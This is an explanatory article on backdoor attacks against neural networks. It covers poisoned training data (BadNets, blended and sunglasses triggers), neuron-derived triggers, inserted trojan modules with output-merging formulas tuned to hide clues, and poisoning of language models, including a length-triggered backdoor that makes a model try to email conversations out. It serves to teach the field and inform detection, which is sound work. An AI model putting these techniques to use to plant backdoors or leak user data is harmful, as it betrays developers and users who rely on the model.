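# Backdoor attacks on neural networks and the use of interpretation to detect infected models

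## What an infected model is, and who has to find it

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a neural network before anyone uses the network. The network then works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a particular pattern. Researchers also call these trojan attacks, and describe the affected network as "backdoored", "trojaned" or "infected". Much of the early work concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. They are the simplest setting for seeing how a backdoor works and how somebody might find one.

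Take a classifier for traffic signs with 43 labels, the number in GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs that researchers often use for such tests. It labels a photograph of a stop sign "stop", in sun or rain and from any ordinary angle. Then someone puts a small sticker on the sign and the label becomes "speed limit". Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this with a real sign near their office and a yellow Post-it note, and their infected network returned "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (Their network distinguished only three groups of signs, so the 43-label classifier is an illustration and not a copy of their experiment.)

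### Neurons, scores and gradients

A network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. With inputs 0.5 and 1, weights 2 and −0.4 and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 0.7. A common choice of function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the activation is also 0.7. For a whole layer the same calculation reads

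$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before and $a_0$ is the picture itself. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs on labelled examples come close to the correct labels. Unless the attacker changes the structure of the network, a backdoor has to sit in those same weights and biases.

The last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Suppose "stop" has a logit of 6, "speed limit" has 2 and the other 41 labels have 0. The probabilities are then about 0.89 for "stop", 0.016 for "speed limit" and 0.002 for each of the rest. If a sticker raises the "speed limit" logit to 10 and leaves the other logits unchanged, "speed limit" gets 0.98 and "stop" falls to 0.02. A label's probability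 can therefore change even when its own logit doesn't. For this reason, *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019), an early detector built on explanations of a network's outputs, omits the softmax step and uses the raw scores.

The gradient of an output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel changes very slightly. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the "speed limit" logit by 0.03, the gradient is 3; a negative gradient means that brightening the pixel lowers the logit. Someone who has the weights can compute the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network and arrange the values in the shape of the picture to make a heatmap. However, a gradient describes only tiny changes around one particular picture. A sticker is a large change, so gradients on a clean picture may not predict its effect.

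### Trigger, target label and two success rates

The trigger is the pattern that switches the backdoor on, here the sticker. The target label is the class that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive, here "speed limit". A clean input is one without the trigger. For a sticker-like trigger, Huang and colleagues write the triggered picture as

$$x_b = x(1-m) + p\,m,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels the sticker covers and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is the sticker's own pattern. Not every trigger fits this formula. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, also list faint patterns blended over the whole image, ordinary objects such as a pair of glasses, and slight geometric warps.

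Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. Abbasi and colleagues write them as

$$\mathrm{CA} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \mathrm{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\mathrm{target}}],$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct label and $T(x)$ the picture after the attacker has added the trigger. If the sign classifier labels 950 of 1,000 clean test photographs correctly, its clean accuracy is 95%. If 980 of the same photographs come out as "speed limit" once they carry the sticker, the attack success rate is 98%. A small wrinkle in the formula is that it also counts photographs whose true label was "speed limit" all along. With 43 equally common labels, a perfect and perfectly innocent classifier would score about 2.3%.

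The attacker needs both numbers to be high. A drop in clean accuracy reveals the attack, so Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the change in clean accuracy as a measure of stealth. In untargeted attacks, any wrong label will do, but the detectors discussed here are designed to find a target label. The usual definition of an infected model also assumes one. For example, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) defines an infected classifier as one that assigns the target label to any input with the trigger.

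### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Stickers on road signs also appear in the literature on adversarial examples, which have a similar effect to backdoors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an adversarial example as an input whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with minimal alteration. Unlike a backdoor attack, this exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, and nobody has tampered with the network.

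*An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from adversarial attacks in three ways. First, someone deliberately puts a backdoor into the network beforehand, while an adversarial attack exploits behaviour the network already has. Second, a backdoor attacker can choose any trigger and then make the network respond to it, while adversarial patterns are computed from the finished network and usually look like irregular noise. Third, one trigger works on any input, while an attacker normally has to compute a new adversarial pattern for each picture.

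The last contrast has exceptions on both sides. NIST describes universal perturbations, small alterations that cause misclassification when an attacker adds them to most images, and these work on networks without a backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues describe backdoors in which a generator produces a separate trigger for each picture. The remaining difference is where the behaviour came from, which a detector cannot see because it has only the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as very similar in behaviour. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. A detector that finds a patch that forces a strong misclassification may have found either one. The programme's evaluation team tried to separate the two by making its test models accurate and reasonably resistant to adversarial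 examples, but false alarms were still a major problem. Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", false shortcuts that a network learns from data nobody has tampered with, such as a link between cows and grass. An attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger.

Gu and colleagues doubt that solving adversarial examples would also solve backdoors, because recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is part of what a network is meant to do. A classifier that responds to a yellow square used as a backdoor trigger is doing the same sort of thing as one that responds to the red octagon of a stop sign.

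### Who can plant a backdoor, and what the defender has

The most powerful attacker is a hired trainer. Gu and colleagues describe a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and sends its design and a set of training pictures to an outside firm, which returns the trained weights. The user tests the network on held-back pictures and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a set threshold. The firm can add doctored pictures to the training set, change the training settings or write the weights directly. It cannot change the network's design, because the user specified it and would notice.

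A data supplier can plant a backdoor without access to the neural network. Reese and colleagues describe a weakness that Will Pearce presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2023. Large image collections are often scattered over many web domains, some of which expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images it hosts, and developers who still trust the old list of addresses will download the replacements.

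A backdoor can also be introduced by the publisher of a downloadable model or by anyone who can tamper with the download. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of its kind, and found 22 entries without a checksum, a digital fingerprint used to verify a file. Another model's file did not match its published checksum, and none of the 24 comments on that entry mentioned the mismatch.

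Finally, an employee or an intruder may gain access to the weights after training. Reese and colleagues cite researchers at the security company Wiz who used insecure settings on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to get into private models. An attacker with this access may need little else. Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who has neither the training data nor the means to retrain, and who adds 32 neurons and some connections to a finished network. Abbasi and colleagues review attacks on the memory of the machine that runs the model, where flipping a single bit can be enough.

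As of January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in models outside laboratories. Scans of public model repositories with the programme's detection methods revealed no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The malicious models that people have found in repositories carried ordinary harmful code and had no trigger. These findings are only partly reassuring, because a good backdoor goes unnoticed.

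The defender is usually the buyer or user of the model. Huang and colleagues assume the defender has the weights and some clean pictures, but no pictures with the trigger, since only the attacker has those. In *ArcGen* (2025), the defender can only submit inputs and read the output probabilities, and knows roughly what kind of data the model was trained on. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the defender has no pictures and can only feed numbers into the final part of the network and observe the logits. These assumptions determine which methods the defender can use. For example, computing a heatmap from exact gradients requires the weights, so the defender in *ArcGen* could at best estimate one using many queries. Two detectors with the same score may therefore have had tasks of very different difficulty.

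### Checking the model and checking the input

Model-level detection aims to determine whether a model contains a backdoor before anyone relies on it, without using any triggered inputs. Often it also aims to identify which label the backdoor targets. For each label, Neural Cleanse, a well-known method, searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign that label to pictures of all kinds. It flags the model if one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

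Input-level detection means checking an incoming picture for a trigger while the model is in use. A standard example is STRIP, which overlays other images on the picture and measures how much the model's predictions vary. The predictions for a clean stop sign should vary a good deal, but if the sign has the sticker on it, they tend to stay at "speed limit" because the trigger overrides whatever else is in the picture.

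Detecting an infected model and detecting an input that contains the trigger are different tasks, but it is easy to quote a result on one as if it settled the other. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which presents an attack that combines hardware and model, separates "backdoor model detection" from "backdoor sample detection" but places both under "model-level defenses". Both tasks can also use interpretation. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier system, SentiNet, that uses interpretability techniques to locate the suspicious region of a picture, and it works only when the picture contains the trigger. Their own method computes its heatmaps from clean pictures. Spotting a sticker in the heatmap of a photograph that contains it is much easier than inferring from clean photographs that some sticker would activate the backdoor.

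The same error rate also has different consequences for model-level and input-level detection. With a 2% false-alarm rate at the model level, a buyer rejects one sound model in fifty. At the input level, a car that passes 1,000 signs a day would raise 20 false alarms daily. But if model-level detection misses an infected model, the attacker can use the trigger repeatedly. TrojAI concentrated on the model level because many organisations get finished models from others and can see little or none of the training data.

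### Why look inside the network

Measuring a purchased classifier's accuracy won't reveal a backdoor, because backdoors are designed to activate only when a trigger is present, and the test pictures don't contain one. The buyer also can't find the trigger by trying every possible sticker. A patch of four by four pixels, each black or white, has 65,536 possible patterns, which a computer could work through. With 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ patterns, and variations in colour, size and position add more.

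Yet the rule has to be somewhere in the network. The infected sign classifier performs a calculation that responds to the sticker and raises the "speed limit" score. A defender with the weights has access to that calculation, but it is hard to interpret. Tang and colleagues point out that an analyst can read ordinary software line by line, while a network remains close to a black box even for someone who knows its structure and every weight. Interpretation methods try to make networks easier to understand by linking an output to the pixels that influence it, or a neuron to the patterns that activate it. Huang and colleagues reason that if a network's output depends on a part of the picture with no useful information about the sign, a backdoor is a likely explanation.

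A serious objection to this is that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack, a result NIST cites from Khaddaj and colleagues. In the training data, a yellow square that predicts "speed limit" is a regularity like any other. Any detector therefore has to start from a guess about how planted rules differ from learned ones. Huang and colleagues assume that the heatmap for the target label will stand out from those of the other labels. Tang and colleagues, who sketch a detector alongside their attack, assume that neurons tied to a trigger respond to unusually small patterns.

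## Planting a backdoor through poisoned training data

One way to plant a backdoor is to change part of a network's training data and then train the network as usual. Researchers call this data poisoning. Training produces weights that contain the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't have to set any by hand. Gu et al. used this method to make their BadNets, and Huang et al. and Tang et al. later used it to produce infected models for testing detectors.

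### The BadNets procedure

The attacker chooses a trigger and a target label, say a yellow square and "speed limit". They copy some of the training pictures at random, add the trigger to each copy and change its label to "speed limit". They then add the copies to the training set, keeping the originals, and train the network on the combined set. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust settings such as the step size, which controls how far the weights move at each update, to get the training error to settle. An attacker who only supplies data can't change these settings, unlike one hired to train the network.

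To add the trigger, the attacker uses the stamping formula given earlier,

$$x' = x(1-m) + p\,m,$$

where $x'$ is the triggered picture. Take four neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The trigger covers the last two, so the mask $m$ is 0, 0, 1, 1. Its pattern $p$ is a white pixel followed by a black one. The first two pixels keep their values because the mask is 0 there. The third becomes 0.4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the fourth becomes 0.7 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The row now reads 0.2, 0.5, 1, 0. In a colour picture, the same calculation applies separately to the red, green and blue values.

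To add the trigger to real photographs, Gu and colleagues scaled it to the size of each traffic sign, using boxes in the training data that mark where the signs are. The data didn't include the signs' angles, so they couldn't tilt the trigger to match.

### Why ordinary training learns both rules

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels in the training set. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for each picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the listed label. On a poisoned training set, the total loss is

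$$L = \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(f(x), y) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell(f(x'), y_{\text{target}}).$$

Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has the label "stop" and its triggered copy has the label "speed limit". A network that ignored the sticker would have to give the same answer for both, so at best it could give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 per picture. A network that responds to the sticker can give each picture its listed label with a probability of 0.99, which reduces the loss to 0.01. The two pictures differ only in the sticker, so even a network that memorised its training pictures one by one would need the sticker to tell them apart.

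The new rule also barely reduces the network's accuracy on clean pictures. They don't contain the sticker, so a part of the network that responds only to the sticker doesn't change their scores. The attacker can help keep the rule from affecting clean pictures by choosing a trigger that never occurs naturally. In their experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in the bottom right corner, after checking that this corner was dark in every clean picture.

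If attackers could change a network's design, they could run two classifiers side by side, one with correct labels and one with altered labels, and add a third network that detects the trigger and chooses between them. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a standard network could do all of this with its existing neurons, which was not obvious in advance.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

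They started with MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in the picture, and two fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Without a backdoor, it classified 99.5% of digits correctly. They tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels.

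BadNets tested a single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the clean network, and at most 0.09% of triggered digits failed to receive the target label. In a separate "all-to-all" attack, the trigger raises every digit's label by one, so a 3 is classified as a 4. The infected network had an average error of 0.48% on clean digits, against 0.50% for the clean network, and 0.56% on triggered digits. Because all ten labels are targets, a detector that looks for a single unusual label may miss this attack.

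The traffic-sign experiments used 8,612 photographs of US signs, grouped into stop, speed limit and warning signs. The network was Faster R-CNN, which finds signs in a photograph and then classifies them. Gu and colleagues used three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. For each trigger, they trained a separate network to label stop signs carrying that trigger as "speed limit".

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
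|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Overall accuracy is close to normal, so a buyer who checks only that figure would probably accept any of the three networks. However, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in all three, and by 12 points in the network trained with the bomb trigger. A buyer could have noticed this by comparing the accuracy for each label with that of a clean network, but buyers rarely have a clean network.

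Gu and colleagues also trained a network to give triggered signs a random wrong label. It classified only 1.3% of them correctly. The clean network classified 82.0% of signs correctly with the same yellow square on them and 90.0% without it, so the square makes signs somewhat harder to recognise even without a backdoor.

Partial retraining doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. To imitate a user who adapts a downloaded model, Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of an infected US network and retrained its fully connected layers on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish network has different labels, so the attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy on triggered signs, whatever the wrong answers are. The network classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly, while a Swedish network made from a clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. To strengthen this modest effect,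 they multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20 before retraining. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on triggered signs, but it also fell to 68.3% on clean signs. The 25% drop reported in the abstract of *BadNets* comes from this strengthened version.

### How much poisoned data an attack needs

In the digit experiments, a larger poisoned share made the attack more reliable but increased the error on clean digits. The attack still worked when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set. In other work, Huang and colleagues used a share of 1% and Tang and colleagues used 20%. Of the 35,288 training pictures that Tang and colleagues took from GTSRB, those shares would be about 353 and 7,058 pictures.

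Tang and colleagues added the poisoned copies to the original data, so 7,058 copies make up 17% of a final training set of about 42,346 pictures. The share within the target label is much higher. With 43 labels, an average label has about 821 clean pictures. Adding 353 poisoned ones means that about 30% of the pictures with the target label contain the trigger, and adding 7,058 raises this to about 90%. Anyone with access to the training pictures for that label would soon find the trigger.

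The large amount of poisoned data may also explain why BadNets gets weaker when the attacker wants many target labels, each with its own trigger. Tang and colleagues tested BadNets with multiple target labels on GTSRB and on PubFig, a collection of face photographs.

| Target labels | GTSRB: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy lost | PubFig: attack success | PubFig: clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
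| 1 | 97.4% | 0.3 points | 98.4% | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.5 points | 87.9% | 4.4 points |
| 4 | 67.8% | 1.0 point | 76.2% | 4.7 points |
| 8 | 52.3% | 2.4 points | 57.1% | 5.9 points |

Tang and colleagues suggest, as "one possible explanation", that each label needs its own large set of poisoned pictures and that training on so much contaminated data damages the attack. They used the same recipe for each label, so eight labels on GTSRB would mean about 56,000 poisoned pictures next to 35,288 clean ones. But the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. The triggers were all grey patches of different shades, which the network may have confused with one another, and training on GTSRB lasted only ten passes through the data. BadNets was also only a baseline for their own attack, TrojanNet, which adds a small module to an already trained network. Having many target labels doesn't always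 defeat data poisoning, since the all-to-all attack on digits had ten and still succeeded more than 99% of the time, although it used only one trigger and a much easier task.

### Triggers and labels that are harder to notice

A bright square in the corner is easy to see in a training picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who has to hide the trigger from people checking the data. This attacker knows neither the network nor the rest of the training set and can add only a few pictures. In their blended attack, the attacker mixes a pattern $k$ faintly into the whole picture:

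$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

This is the stamping formula with the mask set to $\alpha$ at every pixel. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the pattern alternates between white and black, the four pixels from the earlier example change from 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 to 0.36, 0.40, 0.52, 0.56. The success rate rises with $\alpha$, so the attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training pictures, which somebody might inspect, and a larger one when using the backdoor.

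Chen and colleagues tested face recognition with about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. With 115 blended pictures, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those pictures were about 0.02% of the data but, as with the traffic signs, a larger share of the target label. If the target person had an average number of pictures, roughly a fifth of the pictures labeled with that person's name would be poisoned.

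A pattern spread over the whole picture is hard to produce in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also used sunglasses as a trigger. With 57 poisoned pictures, the network gave people wearing the sunglasses the target label more than 90% of the time. The same number was enough when the sunglasses were only 20% opaque in the training pictures but fully visible in the attack. They needed just five poisoned pictures for a narrower backdoor, which made the network misidentify one particular photograph and slightly noisy versions of it.

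All of these pictures are still mislabeled, which a careful checker could notice. Clean-label attacks, one of the two main categories of trojan attack in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, avoid this by keeping the correct labels on the poisoned pictures.

### Trojaning Attack: building the trigger from a neuron

People who publish a network often keep its training data private. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) developed an attack that requires the finished network but none of its training data. The attacker computes the trigger and a substitute training set from the network.

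The attacker begins with the trigger's outline and position. In the main example, this is the outline of the Apple logo on a picture of a face. Then the attacker chooses a neuron in a hidden layer, one between the input and the output. Some neurons barely respond to changes in the trigger area, so Liu and colleagues pick a well-connected one: they add up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and take the neuron with the largest total. An optimisation procedure then changes the colours inside the outline, and nothing outside it, to reduce

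$$(v - f_n(x))^2,$$

where $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $v$ is a high value chosen by the attacker. In the example, the plain logo produces an activation of 0.1. After the optimisation, a logo filled with irregular colours produces an activation of 10.

The attacker now needs training pictures. For each person the network can recognise, they start from an average of many faces in an unrelated public collection and adjust the pixels until the network assigns that person's label with near certainty. The result usually looks nothing like the person, but it helps preserve the network's normal behaviour during retraining. Smoothing out sharp differences between neighbouring pixels improves the pictures. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, the infected face network classified 71.4% of the original data correctly after retraining on smoothed pictures, and 69.7% after retraining on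 unsmoothed ones.

From here the method resembles BadNets. The attacker adds the trigger to a copy of each substitute picture, gives the copy the target label and retrains the network on both versions. Retraining changes only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output. It strengthens the connection from the neuron to the target label and weakens other connections to that label, so that the network doesn't choose the label too often for clean pictures.

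Liu and colleagues attacked five networks. Four recognised faces, speech, age and the attitude of a sentence, and the fifth drove a simulated car. On average, the attack added 2.35% to the error on the original data. It succeeded on 96.58% of triggered inputs from the original data and 97.15% of those from other sources. The attack took from minutes to hours on a laptop.

They also tried letting the attacker choose any logo, but this hardly worked. An arbitrary logo affects many neurons slightly and none strongly, so retraining has to make large changes that disturb normal behaviour. The attacker therefore can't choose the trigger freely, but doesn't need the training data. The attacker also computes an irregular pattern from a finished network, as with adversarial examples, which weakens one of the contrasts that Tang and colleagues draw between those and backdoors. When Tang and colleagues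 compared attacks, they ran Trojaning Attack with real training pictures to save time, so their results don't show how well it works without them.

### Poisoning language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples to make it a useful assistant. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage.

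Researchers used to assume that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning a larger model would take more documents, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest, all from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

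They measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text was visibly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

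Part of the reason may be that, as with the sticker, text without the trigger doesn't directly contradict the backdoor, however much of it there is. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a 6.9-billion-parameter model's output from English to German. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each update contained more of them. However, this backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text alone.

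Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The number of poisoned documents is therefore more informative than their percentage of the training data, at least for these models and behaviours. But 250 documents is not a general threshold for planting a backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model safe to release.

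*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, whereas the attacks described so far use something in its content. A language model can detect length because it receives information about the position of each token, which it needs to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The poisoned examples are ordinary texts of a certain length with changed labels or answers. After training on them, the model gives the attacker's answer whenever an input is long enough, and the input contains no suspicious word for a filter to find.

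The main tests used models with 4 to 7 billion parameters that sorted news articles by topic. The average attack success rate was 91.43% with 90 poisoned examples and rose to nearly 100% when about 5% of the training data was poisoned. A clean model scores about 25% on this measure because roughly a quarter of the articles belong to the target topic. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed on the news task, but it fell by about 5.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

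Unlike a sticker, a length trigger also appears in clean data, which is full of long inputs whose correct labels contradict the backdoor. Wen and colleagues added 100 such examples to the training data to test their effect. The attack's success rate fell to 78.12% when the trigger was one exact length, but remained at 94.90% when the trigger was any length above a threshold.

They also tested whether an infected model was responding to the number of tokens or to the distances between them. They gave it short texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below its threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect, and 24.2% of the texts received the target label, about what one would expect from a clean model. Doubling the spacing between positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. The model was therefore responding to the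 distances between tokens.

A length trigger can also activate without the attacker present, because an ordinary conversation can grow past the threshold. Wen and colleagues demonstrated a model that then tries to send the conversation to an outside address if the application lets it use tools such as email. They describe this as a proof of concept. The leak would be less direct in an application that asks a person to confirm each message.

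## Planting a backdoor by adding a module or editing a few weights

An attacker who gets hold of a trained network can plant a backdoor without poisoned data. One way is to attach a second, much smaller network that recognises the trigger and overrides the first. TrojanNet, built by Tang and colleagues, does this without changing the original network's weights.

### The triggers and the module

A TrojanNet trigger is a square of four by four pixels that looks like a fragment of a QR code. Five of the pixels are black (0) and the other eleven are white (1). The number of ways to choose five pixels out of sixteen is

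$$\binom{16}{5} = \frac{16\cdot15\cdot14\cdot13\cdot12}{5\cdot4\cdot3\cdot2\cdot1} = 4{,}368,$$

so the attacker has 4,368 triggers, out of the 65,536 black-and-white patterns of this size. Each one can have its own target label. On the sign classifier, one code could produce "speed limit", another "yield" and a third "stop". Tang and colleagues chose these patterns because they rarely appear in ordinary pictures. They are also small. A trigger covers 1.6% of a GTSRB picture, which measures 32 by 32 pixels, and about 0.02% of the 299-by-299-pixel pictures that Tang and colleagues took from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

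The module that recognises the triggers has four layers of eight neurons, followed by an output layer with one neuron per trigger. (Tang and colleagues count 32 neurons, which leaves out the output layer.) Its input is the brightness of the sixteen pixels in one fixed patch of the picture. The output neurons use the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and treats each output separately. All the outputs can therefore be close to zero at once, which would be impossible with a softmax layer because its outputs always add up to 1.

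The attacker trains the module on its own and can then use it on many networks. The training data consists of the 4,368 triggers, each with its own correct output, and noise, for which the correct output is zero everywhere. The noise includes black-and-white patterns that aren't triggers and random patches cut from ImageNet photographs. Tang and colleagues started with 300 passes on triggers alone and then added 10% more noise every 100 passes, which worked faster than a constant mixture.

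According to Tang and colleagues, the module could tell the triggers apart with fewer neurons. It needs more because it is also trained on noise, so that it outputs zero for everything else that might appear in the patch. Otherwise, an ordinary photograph could activate the backdoor and expose it. Training on noise also weakens the gradients that some detectors rely on.

Tang and colleagues tested the module by itself before inserting it into a network. It identified every trigger with a confidence of 1.0. They also tested it on noise, using random patches from five datasets. A patch passed only if every output was below 0.0001, and between 99.85% and 99.98% of patches passed, depending on the dataset. One dataset consisted of spectrum images of spoken digits, since the module works on any input that a network receives as an image.

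To infect a sign classifier, the attacker picks one trigger for each of the 43 labels and deletes the module's other 4,325 output neurons, which leaves only 739 weights and biases. The attacker connects the module's input to the chosen patch, for example in the bottom right corner, and adds a final layer that merges its outputs with those of the classifier. To target only some of the labels, the attacker fills in zeros for the rest.

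Because the patch is fixed, a trigger elsewhere in the picture does nothing. Tang and colleagues moved the triggers around on PubFig face photographs and found that both TrojanNet and BadNets succeeded only near the original position. They made the trigger work over a much larger area by adding another small network, which finds the trigger in the picture and passes it to the module. But this network is one more addition that a defender could notice.

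### How the merged output is computed

The simplest way to merge the two networks is a weighted sum,

$$y_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{origin}},$$

where $y_{\text{trojan}}$ holds the module's outputs, $y_{\text{origin}}$ holds the victim network's probabilities, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Tang and colleagues used 0.7. Suppose both networks are fully confident and a stop sign carries the trigger for "speed limit". Then "speed limit" gets 0.7 and "stop" gets 0.3. Without the trigger, the module contributes nothing and "stop" wins with 0.3.

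At $\alpha = 0.7$, the module overrides a fully confident victim when its own output exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A larger $\alpha$ would let the module override the victim at a lower confidence, but it would also let a stray module output on a clean picture change the label.

A model whose highest score on clean pictures is 0.3 looks untrustworthy, as Tang and colleagues recognised. They therefore divided the weighted sum by a constant $\tau$, called the temperature, and applied softmax:

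$$y_{\text{merge}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{origin}}}{\tau}\right).$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.1 and report that this worked well. With 43 labels and fully confident outputs, the triggered stop sign has a value of 7 for "speed limit", 3 for "stop" and 0 for the other 41 labels. The probability of "speed limit" is

$$\frac{e^7}{e^7 + e^3 + 41} = \frac{1096.6}{1157.7} \approx 0.95.$$

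For the clean stop sign, "stop" has a value of 3 and the other 42 labels have 0, so the probability of "stop" is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + 42} = \frac{20.1}{62.1} \approx 0.32.$$

These figures come from the printed formula, not from measurements of an infected network. If they hold in practice, the softmax step hardly helps. It raises the confidence on a clean sign from 0.30 to 0.32, the most that any clean picture can reach. With 1,000 labels, the correct label gets only about 0.02, but it still ranks first because each of the others gets about 0.001.

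An accuracy test would miss this, because accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, and the formula leaves the order of the labels unchanged when the module outputs zeros. But anyone who looked at the probabilities would see that the classifier never assigns a probability above 32% to the correct label for a plain stop sign.

But a defender can't rely on this clue, because a lower temperature removes it. At a temperature of 0.03, the correct label gets a probability of 0.998 for a clean stop sign, and 0.96 when there are 1,000 labels. The lower temperature also exaggerates the model's confidence on difficult pictures. If the original network gave two labels 0.6 and 0.4, the merged one would give the first about 0.81. A buyer would probably notice this only if they knew the model's usual probabilities.

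### Results and costs

Tang and colleagues inserted TrojanNet into classifiers for four image datasets (GTSRB, PubFig, ImageNet and YouTube Face, which consists of faces from videos) and gave every label its own trigger. For comparison, they ran BadNets and Trojaning Attack with a single target label each.

| Pictures | Labels with a TrojanNet trigger | TrojanNet: attack success | TrojanNet: clean accuracy lost | BadNets: clean accuracy lost | Trojaning Attack: clean accuracy lost |
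|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 43 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.3 points | 0.16 points |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| PubFig | 83 | 100% | 0.1 points | 3.4 points | 1.4 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 100% | 0.1 points | not run | not run |

The older attacks also succeeded nearly every time with their single label, at 97.2% to 98.4% for BadNets and 99.5% to 100% for Trojaning Attack. The attacks differed more in the time and data they needed. Planting one backdoor by retraining took about a tenth of the original training time, or several hours to several days. This was so slow for ImageNet that Tang and colleagues left the older attacks out. Once the module existed, inserting thousands of TrojanNet triggers took a few seconds. TrojanNet also needed none of the poisoned pictures that BadNets requires for each label.

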